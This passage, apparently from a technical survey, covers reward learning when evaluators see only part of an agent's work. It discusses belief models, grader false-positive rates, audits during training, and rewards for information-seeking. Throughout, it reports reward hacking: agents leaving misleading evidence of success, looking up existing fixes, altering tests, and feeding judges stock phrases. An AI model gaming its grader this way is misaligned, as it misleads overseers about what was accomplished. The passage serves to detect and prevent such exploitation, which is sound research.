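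In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the evaluator's comparisons determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, the learner can raise the value of one by 1 and lower the value of the other by 1 without contradicting any of the evaluator's choices. In the first setting, this could raise the return of hiding errors from 3.0 to 3.5 and lower that of logging them from 3.5 to 3.0, reversing their order.

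The second setting has the same problem, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. Stopping after the driver has a true return of 1, and a hidden failure has a true return of −5. The comparisons would also fit returns of −3 and about −4.6, because the evaluator's average for a silent log is −4.4 in both cases. With those alternative returns, logging errors would look best, at −2.5.

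Even an exact belief matrix doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which maximising some of the returns that fit all the comparisons leads to a worse policy than maximising the apparent return.

### What if the belief matrix is slightly wrong?

Lang and colleagues also prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the learned return. The size of these errors depends on the matrix. Suppose the designer of the NumPy task overestimates p_D by 5 percentage points. If the true value is 90 per cent, the learner values a quiet success at 4.5/0.95, or about 4.7, and still chooses the quiet installation. If the true value is 10 per cent, the learner values a quiet success at only 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3. The quiet installation then appears to be worth 1.2, less than the 1.5 for detailed logging, so the learner wrongly chooses detailed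 logging. The designer therefore needs the most precise estimates for explanations that evaluators consider unlikely.

Nobody can write down such a matrix for a real codebase or website because there are too many possible trajectories. Evaluators also don't assign probabilities to whole trajectories.

### Beliefs about features

A person reviewing code is likely to ask whether it runs and whether it is safe. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré therefore replace trajectories with features that matter for the reward. Each trajectory has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator forms beliefs about these strengths from the evidence. The evaluator's score is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The intended return uses the same weights with the true strengths.

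One of their examples has four features. The table gives the strengths that an evaluator believes after reading each block of code:

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it. If the learner has scores only for blocks 1 to 4, the vulnerability column is all zeros, so any weight for vulnerabilities fits, including a positive one that would reward the agent for writing them. Suppose the learner also has a score for block 5, and the evaluator gave block 4 a 2 and block 5 a −3. The two blocks differ only in whether the evaluator believes there is a vulnerability, so the weight for vulnerabilities is −5. If the learner is also told that block 4 is vulnerable, it can correct that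 block's score from 2 to −3.

A belief model is complete if all weights that reproduce the evaluator's scores give the same true returns. This holds whenever the true strengths of every possible trajectory can be formed by adding and subtracting multiples of the rows of believed strengths. A model can be complete even if evaluators often miss a problem, as long as they sometimes notice it and the model captures when they do. Prior knowledge can also make a model complete. In a grid world where the evaluator sees a hand pressing a button only from the side, the model becomes complete once the learner assumes that the scene's orientation doesn't affect the reward.

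### A model's representations as a substitute

The designer still needs to know the features, their true strengths and the evaluator's beliefs about them. Li and colleagues object that belief models require someone to specify belief states by hand, which doesn't carry over to free-form tasks. The feature-based proposal is meant to avoid this manual step by using a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text.

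The substitute only has to cover the evaluator's features, not match them one by one. Coverage means that for any weights the evaluator might have, some weights on the model's representations reproduce both the evaluator's scores and the true returns. If the substitute is also complete, any weights that fit the scores give the right returns. Coverage is plausible because earlier research has found that many human concepts correspond to directions in a model's representations.

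For the refund task, the method would work as follows:

1. Give the model the page that the evaluator saw and record its representation.
2. Fit a linear probe, which is one weight per number in the representation, to predict the evaluator's score.
3. Give the model the full trajectory, including the ledger, and apply the same probe to the new representation.

The model has to misread the page the way the evaluator does. This is easiest when the page lacks the information, because then even a capable model can't recover it. If the evaluator overlooks something on the page, the model has to overlook it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a prompt may change only what the model writes, since other studies have found that a model's representations can show that a statement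 is false even while the model asserts it.

They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments. A first test could use tasks with missing information and a simulator that provides the true returns. The probe would have to beat a standard reward model on episodes where the page and the ledger disagree, the cases the method is meant to handle.

### How errors travel from the model to the reward

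A different kind of error arises if the learner has to infer the hidden state. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that estimates a POMDP from recorded trajectories, uses it to compute beliefs, and then learns a reward from comparisons. They assume that the evaluators' choices follow the beliefs of the true model, so any mismatch comes from the learner. An error in the learned model passes through three stages.

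**From the model to the beliefs.** Each update with a slightly wrong model adds a new error to the belief and also passes on part of the old one. The expected error after t steps is at most

c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α),

where c grows in proportion to the error in the model and α determines how much error carries over. If α is 0.5, the accumulated error never exceeds 2c. The result requires α to be below 1, where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ). Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the same for observations.

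The learner describes an episode by its expected features, such as the probability that the ledger contains the refund, so errors in the beliefs lead to errors in the features. If the features have size at most B_r per step and the average belief error is ε, the difference in features between two T-step episodes is off by at most 4TB_rε.

The error in the learned reward weights is at most the sum of three terms. The first is statistical and shrinks with 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second comes from the belief error ε, and the third from regularisation, a small adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the last two. With the recommended amount of regularisation, they shrink only with √ε, so halving them requires cutting ε to a quarter.

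Suppose evaluators know that the confirmation page shows "success" for half of all missing refunds, while the learner's model puts this figure at 30 per cent. The correct probabilities of a recorded refund are 88 per cent after "success" and 29 per cent after any other page, a difference of 60 points. The learner calculates 93 and 22 per cent, a difference of 70 points. Because it attributes the same choices to a larger difference in belief, it infers a smaller reward for a recorded refund. However many comparisons it receives, it values a recorded refund at about 1.70 more than a missing one, instead of 2. It would then reject a repair that carries a penalty of 1.8 and turns a missing refund into a recorded one. To correct the 30 per cent figure, someone has to compare more pages with the ledger.

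The exact bound does not apply to this task. Reloading the page does not change whether the ledger records the refund, so the two states have no overlap and κ_P is 0. The page probabilities give κ_Φ = 0.55, so α is 2.35. Reloading a page leaves most databases unchanged too, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

The bound also weakens quickly as episodes get longer, because its statistical and belief terms are divided by a number ρ that shrinks exponentially with length. If rewards can range from −0.1 to 0.1 per step, ρ is about 1/150 for 25 steps and 1/22,000 for 50. The experiments used synthetic data, so there is no direct evidence of how large these errors are for language agents. The bound is more useful for deciding what to measure. If the learned reward stops improving as comparisons accumulate, the designer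 should check the model of the environment before collecting more.

### When the hidden variable is in the evaluator

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF*, Kausik and colleagues (2024) consider the opposite case, where the learner can see the environment's state but the feedback also depends on an internal state of the evaluator, such as mood, that changes during the episode. A customer who has had to repeat an order number three times may give a low rating to a refund that went through correctly. The ledger would not explain that rating, so the learner needs the conversation history to estimate how the customer felt.

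The designer also has to decide whether the evaluator's internal state should count. The company wants to avoid customer frustration, so the intended reward should include it. If a paid reviewer gives lower scores at the end of a long shift, the designer should estimate and remove that effect. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators have no such internal state, so their method would incorrectly treat both effects as information about the outcome.

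### Giving evaluators better evidence

All of these corrections rely on a model of something nobody can observe directly. Often the designer can instead give evaluators more information, at least in some episodes.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap evaluations from partial evidence with a few expensive ones from full evidence. In the first matrix example, no number of page comparisons can show how much worse the wrong card is than the right one. If evaluators instead compare the two outcomes using bank records, 100 comparisons estimate the difference of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3 (for β = 1). *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of evaluation.

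The expensive reviews can also supply part of the belief matrix. A reviewer can first look at the page and estimate the probability that the refund exists, then see the ledger and score the episode again. The estimate measures the reviewer's belief, and the new score does not depend on that belief. The probabilities people state may differ from the ones behind their choices, so the designer should check that the stated probabilities predict the original comparisons.

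A designer can ask customers for feedback after the consequences appear. A week after the chat, a customer knows whether the refund arrived and can judge the outcome directly. However, the customers who reply may not be typical. Suppose 12 per cent of the refunds reported on "success" pages never arrived. If 60 per cent of the customers without a refund reply, but only 20 per cent of those with one, missing refunds make up 29 per cent of the replies. Following up with a small random sample until nearly everyone answers gives a better estimate than collecting more voluntary replies. The answers also describe the agent as it was a week earlier, which matters if training has changed it since. A designer who cannot wait can show evaluators simulated consequences, as in *RLHS*, but errors in the simulation then become errors in the feedback.

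**Questioning the agent.** Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators ask the agent about facts that matter for the reward. This could remove the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but it requires a way to get truthful answers in terms people understand. Lang and colleagues describe this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, as unsolved. An agent rewarded for apparent success has a reason to answer "yes" whether or not the refund exists. Even an honest agent that has seen only the "success" page can say no more than "probably, about 88 per cent". Questions are most useful when the evaluator can check the answer, for example by asking for the ledger entry number and looking it up. Li and colleagues instead have a second model review the full trajectory and penalise the agent for any deception that a separate verifier confirms.

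## Measuring the grader's errors and what training does with them

Checking a sample of episodes against the ledger shows how often a grader is wrong, but not whether the agent can learn to cause those mistakes. The second question matters more once training begins, because a grader that looks acceptable at the start can end up rewarding mostly failures.

### Error rates from a labelled sample

A pass/fail grader has two error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed episodes that it rewards, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful episodes that it rejects. The confirmation-page grader in the background section wrongly rewarded 10 of 100 episodes, but only 20 of the 100 were failures, so its FPR is 10/20, or 50 per cent.

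Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 per cent of its episodes, and the grader has a false-positive rate of 22 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 episodes:

| | Rewarded | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Failure | 154 | 546 | 700 |
| Total | 424 | 576 | 1,000 |

The measured success rate is 42.4 per cent, but the true rate is 30 per cent. Of the 424 rewarded episodes, 154 (36 per cent) are failures. That share is well above the 22 per cent of failures that the grader rewards, because the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

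To estimate the two rates, a designer can draw 200 episodes at random and have someone establish what really happened in each. About 140 will be failures and 60 successes, which gives 95 per cent margins of about 7 points for the false-positive rate and 8 for the false-negative rate. The designer can also sample by verdict. Among 100 rewarded and 100 rejected episodes, reviewers should find about 36 failures and 5 successes respectively. Weighting these by how common each verdict is gives

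FPR = (0.424 × 0.36) / (0.424 × 0.36 + 0.576 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

Checking only rewarded episodes would give the 36 per cent but neither error rate.

The sample should not include episodes the designer used to tune the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels on 80 per cent of the 15 cases used for tuning and 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54.

Once the rates are known, the designer can correct the measured success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the standard formula

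true success rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR),

which here gives (0.424 − 0.22)/0.68 = 0.30. With 1,000 graded episodes and 200 labelled ones, their variance formula gives a margin of about 9 points. The 200 labels alone would give the success rate to within about 6 points, so in this example the correction is useful only if the designer wants to reuse old labels for a new version of the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such reuse assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates for both agents. Training can easily break that assumption.

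### Why accuracy and agreement mislead

The grader in the example is right 81.6 per cent of the time. The table compares it with a grader that rewards everything, assuming the agent succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

| | Grader in the example | Rewards everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 30% succeed | 81.6% | 30.0% |
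| Accuracy, 95% succeed | 89.4% | 95.0% |
| Kappa, 30% succeed | 0.61 | 0 |
| Kappa, 95% succeed | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 − FPR − FNR, either case | 0.68 | 0 |

When most episodes succeed, the useless grader has the higher accuracy. Kappa shows that it is useless, but also makes the other grader look much worse than before, even though that grader's error rates have not changed. A random sample of 200 episodes would also contain only about 10 failures, which would increase the margin of error on the false-positive rate to about 26 percentage points, so the designer would have to look for failures deliberately.

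*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J, the quantity in the last row, or the equivalent balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2. If one agent's true success rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, a grader with J = 0.68 will show a difference of 6.8 points, provided it has the same error rates for both. In 75.2 per cent of 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best. The figure was 67.5 per cent when judges were chosen by accuracy and 61.7 per cent when they were chosen by F1.

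### How random errors scale the learning signal

The same J appears in group-based reinforcement learning methods, such as the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The agent attempts one task several times, and the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

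Assume that the errors are random, so every failure has the same chance of being rewarded whatever the agent did. Let s be the true success rate on the task, and let the group be large:

1. A success earns 1 − FNR on average, and a failure earns FPR.
2. The group average is s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR, which equals FPR + sJ.
3. Subtracting it leaves an average advantage of J(1 − s) for a success and −Js for a failure.

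A perfect grader would give a success an advantage of 1 − s and a failure an advantage of −s, so random errors multiply both by J = 1 − FPR − FNR. In the example, J is 1 − 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.68, which shrinks the advantage of a success from 0.70 to 0.476 and that of a failure from −0.30 to −0.204.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the errors raise from 0.46 to 0.49. After this division, the signal is 0.63 times its original size.

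*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens over a whole training run. If J is positive, failures gradually disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, failures come to dominate. In this model, random errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. The paper estimates that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but its formulas show that the slowdown can be greater. With a perfect grader, the remaining failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it falls only as 1/t.

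### Where experiments on noise agree and conflict

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors in training. The table shows some of the results it collects for models trained on maths or code with randomly flipped rewards. If a share f of rewards is flipped in both directions, J is 1 − 2f.

| Model or task | What was flipped | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
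| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 72.0% correct, against 75.9% without noise |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 50% of questions | 0 | No learning |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 30% of questions | 0.4 | Collapse |
| Code | Up to 15% of groups | 0.7 or more | Within 2 points of the noise-free run |
| Code | 10% of single attempts | 0.8 | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |

The sign of J predicts the first two results, but J does not explain the other three. Llama collapsed at a value of J that should only have slowed it down, and flipping single attempts did more damage than flipping a larger share of whole groups.

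Some studies appear to conflict because they tested different errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random flips, while Zhu and Kang, who called noisy data "destructive", replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Their losses rose steadily, from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong to 9.8 when all were. The training setup matters too. In another study, which used a fixed budget and a penalty for moving far from the original model, random flips lowered scores by up to 30.7 points. Rad and colleagues' result that errors change only the speed of learning does not cover training with that penalty.

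Purely random rewards have a J of zero, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the benchmark before, or the training algorithm may have amplified behaviours it already had. Researchers disagree about whether to minimise false positives or maximise J. Rad and colleagues' experiments slightly favour avoiding false positives. At J = 0.3, their model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, against 20.8 without noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges that its results do not settle the question.

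The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Errors that depend on what the agent does

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. The error is systematic if its probability also depends on the task and the output, for example on whether the output contains a particular phrase. An agent cannot learn to cause random errors, but it may learn to cause or avoid systematic ones.

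Suppose the agent in the example follows one of two policies in each episode. Policy A tries to issue the refund. Policy B never tries to, but leaves evidence that the grader usually accepts.

| | Share of episodes | True success | Failures rewarded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 33.3% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0% | 94% | 0.94 |

Together, these produce exactly the table of 1,000 episodes above, with 30 per cent success and error rates of 22 and 10 per cent. But B earns more than twice as much as A, so training makes it more common:

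| Share of B | True success | Measured success | False-positive rate | Rewarded episodes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| 50% | 17% | 65% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 88% | 88% | 97% |

The grader's false-positive rate rises, although the grader has not changed, because the agent produces more of the failures that the grader misjudges. This is how deceptive inflation appears in a grader's error rates. The shift can be fast. If each update multiplies a policy's probability by e to the power of its average reward and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, B's probability passes 90 per cent after eight updates.

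If the 22 per cent rate had applied equally to both policies, A would have earned 0.45 and B 0.22, and training would have favoured A. J is 0.68 at the start in both cases, so the designer cannot use it to predict which policy training will favour. That prediction requires the grader's error rate on each kind of behaviour, including rare kinds.

Egashira and colleagues produced both outcomes by adding errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. One checker also accepted answers close to the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right one lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results. Other checkers accepted any output containing a certain word. When the word usually accompanied careful working, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi.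 When it accompanied a habit that produced wrong answers, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under the perfect checker.

Systematic false negatives did less harm. In tests with two models, a checker that rejected every answer in English started with a false-negative rate near 100 per cent. The rate soon fell because one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

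### Agents that learned to exploit their graders

Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has yet studied the grading of agents during training, but at least two 2026 reports do so. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a coding agent to fix bugs in real software projects, with a reward for passing each project's tests. In a second run, a monitor read the full log of each episode and lowered the reward if the agent had taken a shortcut, such as looking up the existing fix. A reviewing agent regularly inspected new episodes and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. These are averages over three benchmarks:

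| | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed using one | 28.6% | 0.6% |

On the tests alone, the first run looks better by almost 8 points. The last figure may be too low, because the monitor used to measure shortcuts was also used to train the agent to avoid the ones it could detect.

The Qwen Team had earlier found a shortcut that resembles policy B at the start of training. The agent retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4.3 per cent of episodes, but passed 72.3 per cent of those, compared with 60.0 per cent overall.

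The other report, *Gaia2* (2026), describes an agent trained to use software tools. In search tasks, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with material that caused the language-model judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

Models can also learn exploits from their training data before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in a form that let them alter the puzzle or its test instead of solving it. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to do so. Before applying reinforcement learning to the other six again, Khalifa and colleagues trained them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2 per cent of them by cheating. After reinforcement learning, two of the six models cheated in most of their attempts,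 one of them in 96 per cent of the final evaluation. The other four cheated rarely or never. Checking the arithmetic would have removed the cheating examples that filtering by measured reward had kept.

Judges that score written answers show the same pattern. In a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, 94 per cent of a model's outputs became a single stock phrase that the judge accepted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of a set of stronger judges. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge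 but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3 per cent of all medical criteria.

Training with incomplete tests does not always lead models to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the two groups' final scores differed by only 0.20 points, and false positives did not become more common during training. The mistakes that passed were ones the models already made, and they differed from task to task, so there was probably no single kind of mistake for training to reinforce. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

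Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives for the main model and found that only 48 per cent were clearly wrong programs. An auditor's evidence can therefore be wrong too, even when it is better than the grader's.

### An audit that runs alongside training

The designer can look for exploitation with repeated checks:

1. Before training, label a random sample of rewarded and rejected episodes and estimate both error rates. Also search for failures that the grader accepts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does with automatically generated cases. Finding none shows only that the grader handled those cases.
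2. Include a few tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that such a case, included by accident, exposed runs that had exploited the grader. Those runs scored 100 per cent on six sets of tests, while honest runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.
3. At regular intervals, draw about 100 high-reward episodes from the current agent. If the reward is only pass or fail, draw them at random from the rewarded episodes. Give reviewers the ledger, the full tool log and, where possible, the customer's bank record, but not the grader's reasons. Check some rejected episodes too.
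4. Compare the share of failures with the share that the original error rates predict, and pause training if it is too high.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why one early check is not enough. They gave judges a known bias in eight settings. The model began to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 steps in six settings and never did in the other two. A check at step 100 would have come too early for four of the six. Once exploitation began, it usually spread widely within another 100 steps, so an audit every 25 to 50 steps is reasonable for runs of this kind.

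A language model can help find suspicious episodes. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used one to score all 1,300 runs of its coding agents from 0 (honest work) to 1. Episodes chosen this way should supplement the random sample, because only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate.

The threshold should take the measured reward into account. If an agent honestly improves from 30 to 60 per cent success, the grader in the example rewards 63 per cent of episodes, and the share of these that are failures should fall from 36 to 14 per cent. A share that stays at 36 per cent while the reward rises is already a warning. For a measured success rate m, the predicted share is

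FPR × (1 − s) / m, with s = (m − FPR)/J.

Suppose the designer pauses training when the observed share is more than 15 points above the prediction. If nothing has changed, an audit of 100 episodes gives a false alarm less than one time in a thousand. If policy B has grown from 10 to 20 per cent of episodes, measured success is 48 per cent and the predicted share is 28 per cent, but the true share is 50 per cent. True success has fallen only from 30 to 27 per cent at that point, and the designer would pause training after about nine audits in ten.

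The margin also has to allow for error in the first estimate. If the true false-positive rate were 29 per cent instead of 22, the observed share would be about 14 points above the prediction even without any exploitation. Labelling 800 episodes at the start instead of 200 would halve the uncertainty in that estimate.

A signal that is easier to obtain may help between audits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the grading criteria in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the criteria. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, this probability approaches the probability it assigns with the criteria in view. With the weak judge, the gap between the two stopped closing at about the time real quality peaked, while the measured reward kept rising.

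After an alarm, the designer should return to the last version of the agent that passed an audit, repair the grader and estimate its error rates again on new episodes. The designer should keep the auditors' evidence out of the reward, because training on it would also favour any behaviour that it wrongly shows to be good. *SpecBench* (2026) keeps a second set of tests hidden from its coding agents for a similar reason, and uses the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests to measure exploitation.

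Using the full check only occasionally in training may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where learning had only stalled, doing this once every 10 steps restored most of it. Where accuracy had collapsed, they needed the perfect checker every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing whatever the faulty checker rewarded, alongside correct work.

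## Whether to reward the agent for finding things out

An agent that sees a "success" page can stop, or it can first open the payment record to check that the refund is there. A reward based on that record already makes checking worthwhile, because an agent that checks can repair failures. A designer might still add a bonus for checking, since it takes effort and fixes nothing by itself, and agents do not always learn to do it. But a careless bonus can teach them to ask pointless questions or report more confidence than they should have.

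### What a look at the ledger is worth

Suppose that reading the payment record costs 0.05 and always shows the truth, and that a missing refund can always be repaired. Repairing a refund that already exists pays the customer twice, which is also worth −1. After a "success" page, the agent's options are:

| Plan | Refund recorded (88%) | Refund missing (12%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | +1 | −1 | 0.77 |
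| Repair without looking | −1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| Look, and repair if the refund is missing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The value of information is the difference between the best expected reward with an observation and the best without it. If r(b, a) is the expected reward of action a under belief b, and bₒ is the belief after observation o, then

value of looking = Σₒ P(o | b) maxₐ r(bₒ, a) − maxₐ r(b, a).

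Here, looking is worth 1 − 0.77, so the agent should look if the penalty for doing so is less than about 0.23. In general, if the agent believes with probability p (at least one half) that the refund exists, looking is worth 2(1 − p). With a penalty of 0.05, the agent should look unless it is at least 97.5 per cent sure that the refund exists. The ledger reward therefore also determines when the agent should stop looking.

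If no repair were possible, looking at the record would be worth nothing, because the agent would stop no matter what the record showed. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) applies the same principle to everything an agent has learned. Watching television may give an agent a lot of information, but that information has no value if it cannot raise the agent's return.

If the agent is rewarded for reaching the confirmation page, it earns 1.00 by stopping at "success" and 0.95 by looking first. Looking lowers the reward by 0.05 and never raises it, so training discourages it.

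### Why agents may still not look

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, gave language agents a simulated robot arm that missed every commanded position by the same amount. With Gemini Flash 2.0, four standard planning methods reached the target in at most 6 per cent of tasks, while a method that prompted the agent to test its assumptions before planning reached it in 80 per cent. With GPT-4o, the standard methods reached it in at most 12 per cent and the new method in 22 per cent, and when the task was to rearrange several stacks of blocks, the new method did worse than the best standard one. Both models are now old, but the arm results show that an agent can fail because it doesn't run a simple test that it is able to run.

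Training on outcomes may not teach an agent to gather information, even when the information would improve its results. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. An agent must choose informative queries and update its beliefs correctly from the answers, and each ability is hard to learn without the other.

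The refund task shows how this can happen. Let c be the share of "success" episodes in which the agent opens the record, and let u be the share of missing refunds that it repairs after seeing that they are missing. Its average reward is

J = 0.77 + c(0.23u − 0.05).

Looking at the record more often raises the reward only if u, the share of missing refunds the agent repairs after looking, is above roughly one in five. If the agent repairs only one in ten, each look lowers the reward by about 0.03 on average, so training makes looking rarer. Increasing u raises the reward at a rate of 0.23c, where c is how often the agent looks, so this gain shrinks as looking gets rarer. The agent can therefore get stuck at a reward near 0.77, although an agent that looked at the record and used it well would earn 0.95.

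Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking and prove a general version. Let I measure how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's queries, and C how much the agent's own belief in the truth rises. When both are low, one training update of size η can raise them by at most about

ΔI ≤ ηαC and ΔC ≤ η(β₁I + β₂C),

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. An agent that starts with low values therefore needs many updates to escape. The theorem doesn't say that it never will. It also treats the training of the two abilities separately and assumes that the expected reward depends only on the agent's final belief in the truth.

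Their experiments fit this account. In simulated patient interviews, the reward of a 7-billion-parameter model rose during training, but its questions did not become more informative. Replacing all the patients' answers with "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 10.75 percentage points before training and by only 5.5 afterwards, so the trained agent depended less on the answers. The researchers also kept the agent's questions but had a better reasoner update the beliefs. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward.

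### Moving credit within an episode

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, marks each query +1 if it brought new evidence and −1 if it did not. It can also mark each belief update by whether the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rose or fell. The marks change the advantage Aₜ, which determines how strongly training reinforces step t:

Aₜ → Aₜ + λuₜ.

If an episode has P positive and N negative marks, uₜ is 1/P for a step marked positive, −1/N for one marked negative and 0 for an unmarked one. With two useful questions and four useless ones, each useful question gets +1/2 and each useless one gets −1/4. These changes in credit always sum to zero, so the agent cannot increase its total credit by collecting positive marks.

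These are test scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Outcome reward only | Queries marked | Queries and updates marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Infer preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Diagnose a patient | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

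The method also helped in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where both the agent and the simulated customer can make repairs. With the outcome reward alone, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. With the marks, it kept using its tools, and its average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the outcome reward alone.

A simpler design adds the same marks directly to the reward. On the task with three attributes per question, this scored 73.7, close to AREW's 80.3. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the marks at random, the simpler design fell to 32.3 and AREW to 65.0. In another test, they turned 30 per cent of the negative marks into positive ones. The agent trained with the simpler design learned to collect positive marks, ending with 5.9 times as much positively marked text as negatively marked text, compared with 1.6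 times for AREW. But it did worse on the task, scoring 23.3 against AREW's 30.7.

The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. With a tenth of the marks flipped, AREW scored 40.0, less than with a fifth flipped, so chance probably has a large effect on single runs. Leaving the reward unchanged does not guarantee the same best policy, because the marks still push the agent towards whatever is marked favourably. A large λ sped up early learning but often led to collapse later.

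### Rewards on beliefs

A designer can also reward certainty itself. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(s) ln b(s), which is 0 when the agent is certain. The reward can be the negative entropy, −H(b), or the drop in entropy at each step, known as the information gain.

In the refund task, the entropy starts at 0.50, falls to 0.36 after a "success" page, and then falls to 0 when the agent checks the ledger, so the agent earns 0.36 for the check. Any other page raises the entropy to 0.60, because the agent becomes less sure of the outcome. The agent therefore loses 0.10 for seeing a useful warning, although the average gain over both kinds of page is 0.11.

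Entropy also treats all facts alike. Finding out which of two equally likely servers handled the request earns ln 2 (about 0.69), almost twice as much as checking the refund. If the server changes at random with every request, the agent can earn this reward again with each new request. Lidayan and colleagues describe the classic case, in which an agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things gets stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random. The designer can avoid this problem by computing the entropy only over facts that affect the intended reward.

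### Rewards for correct predictions

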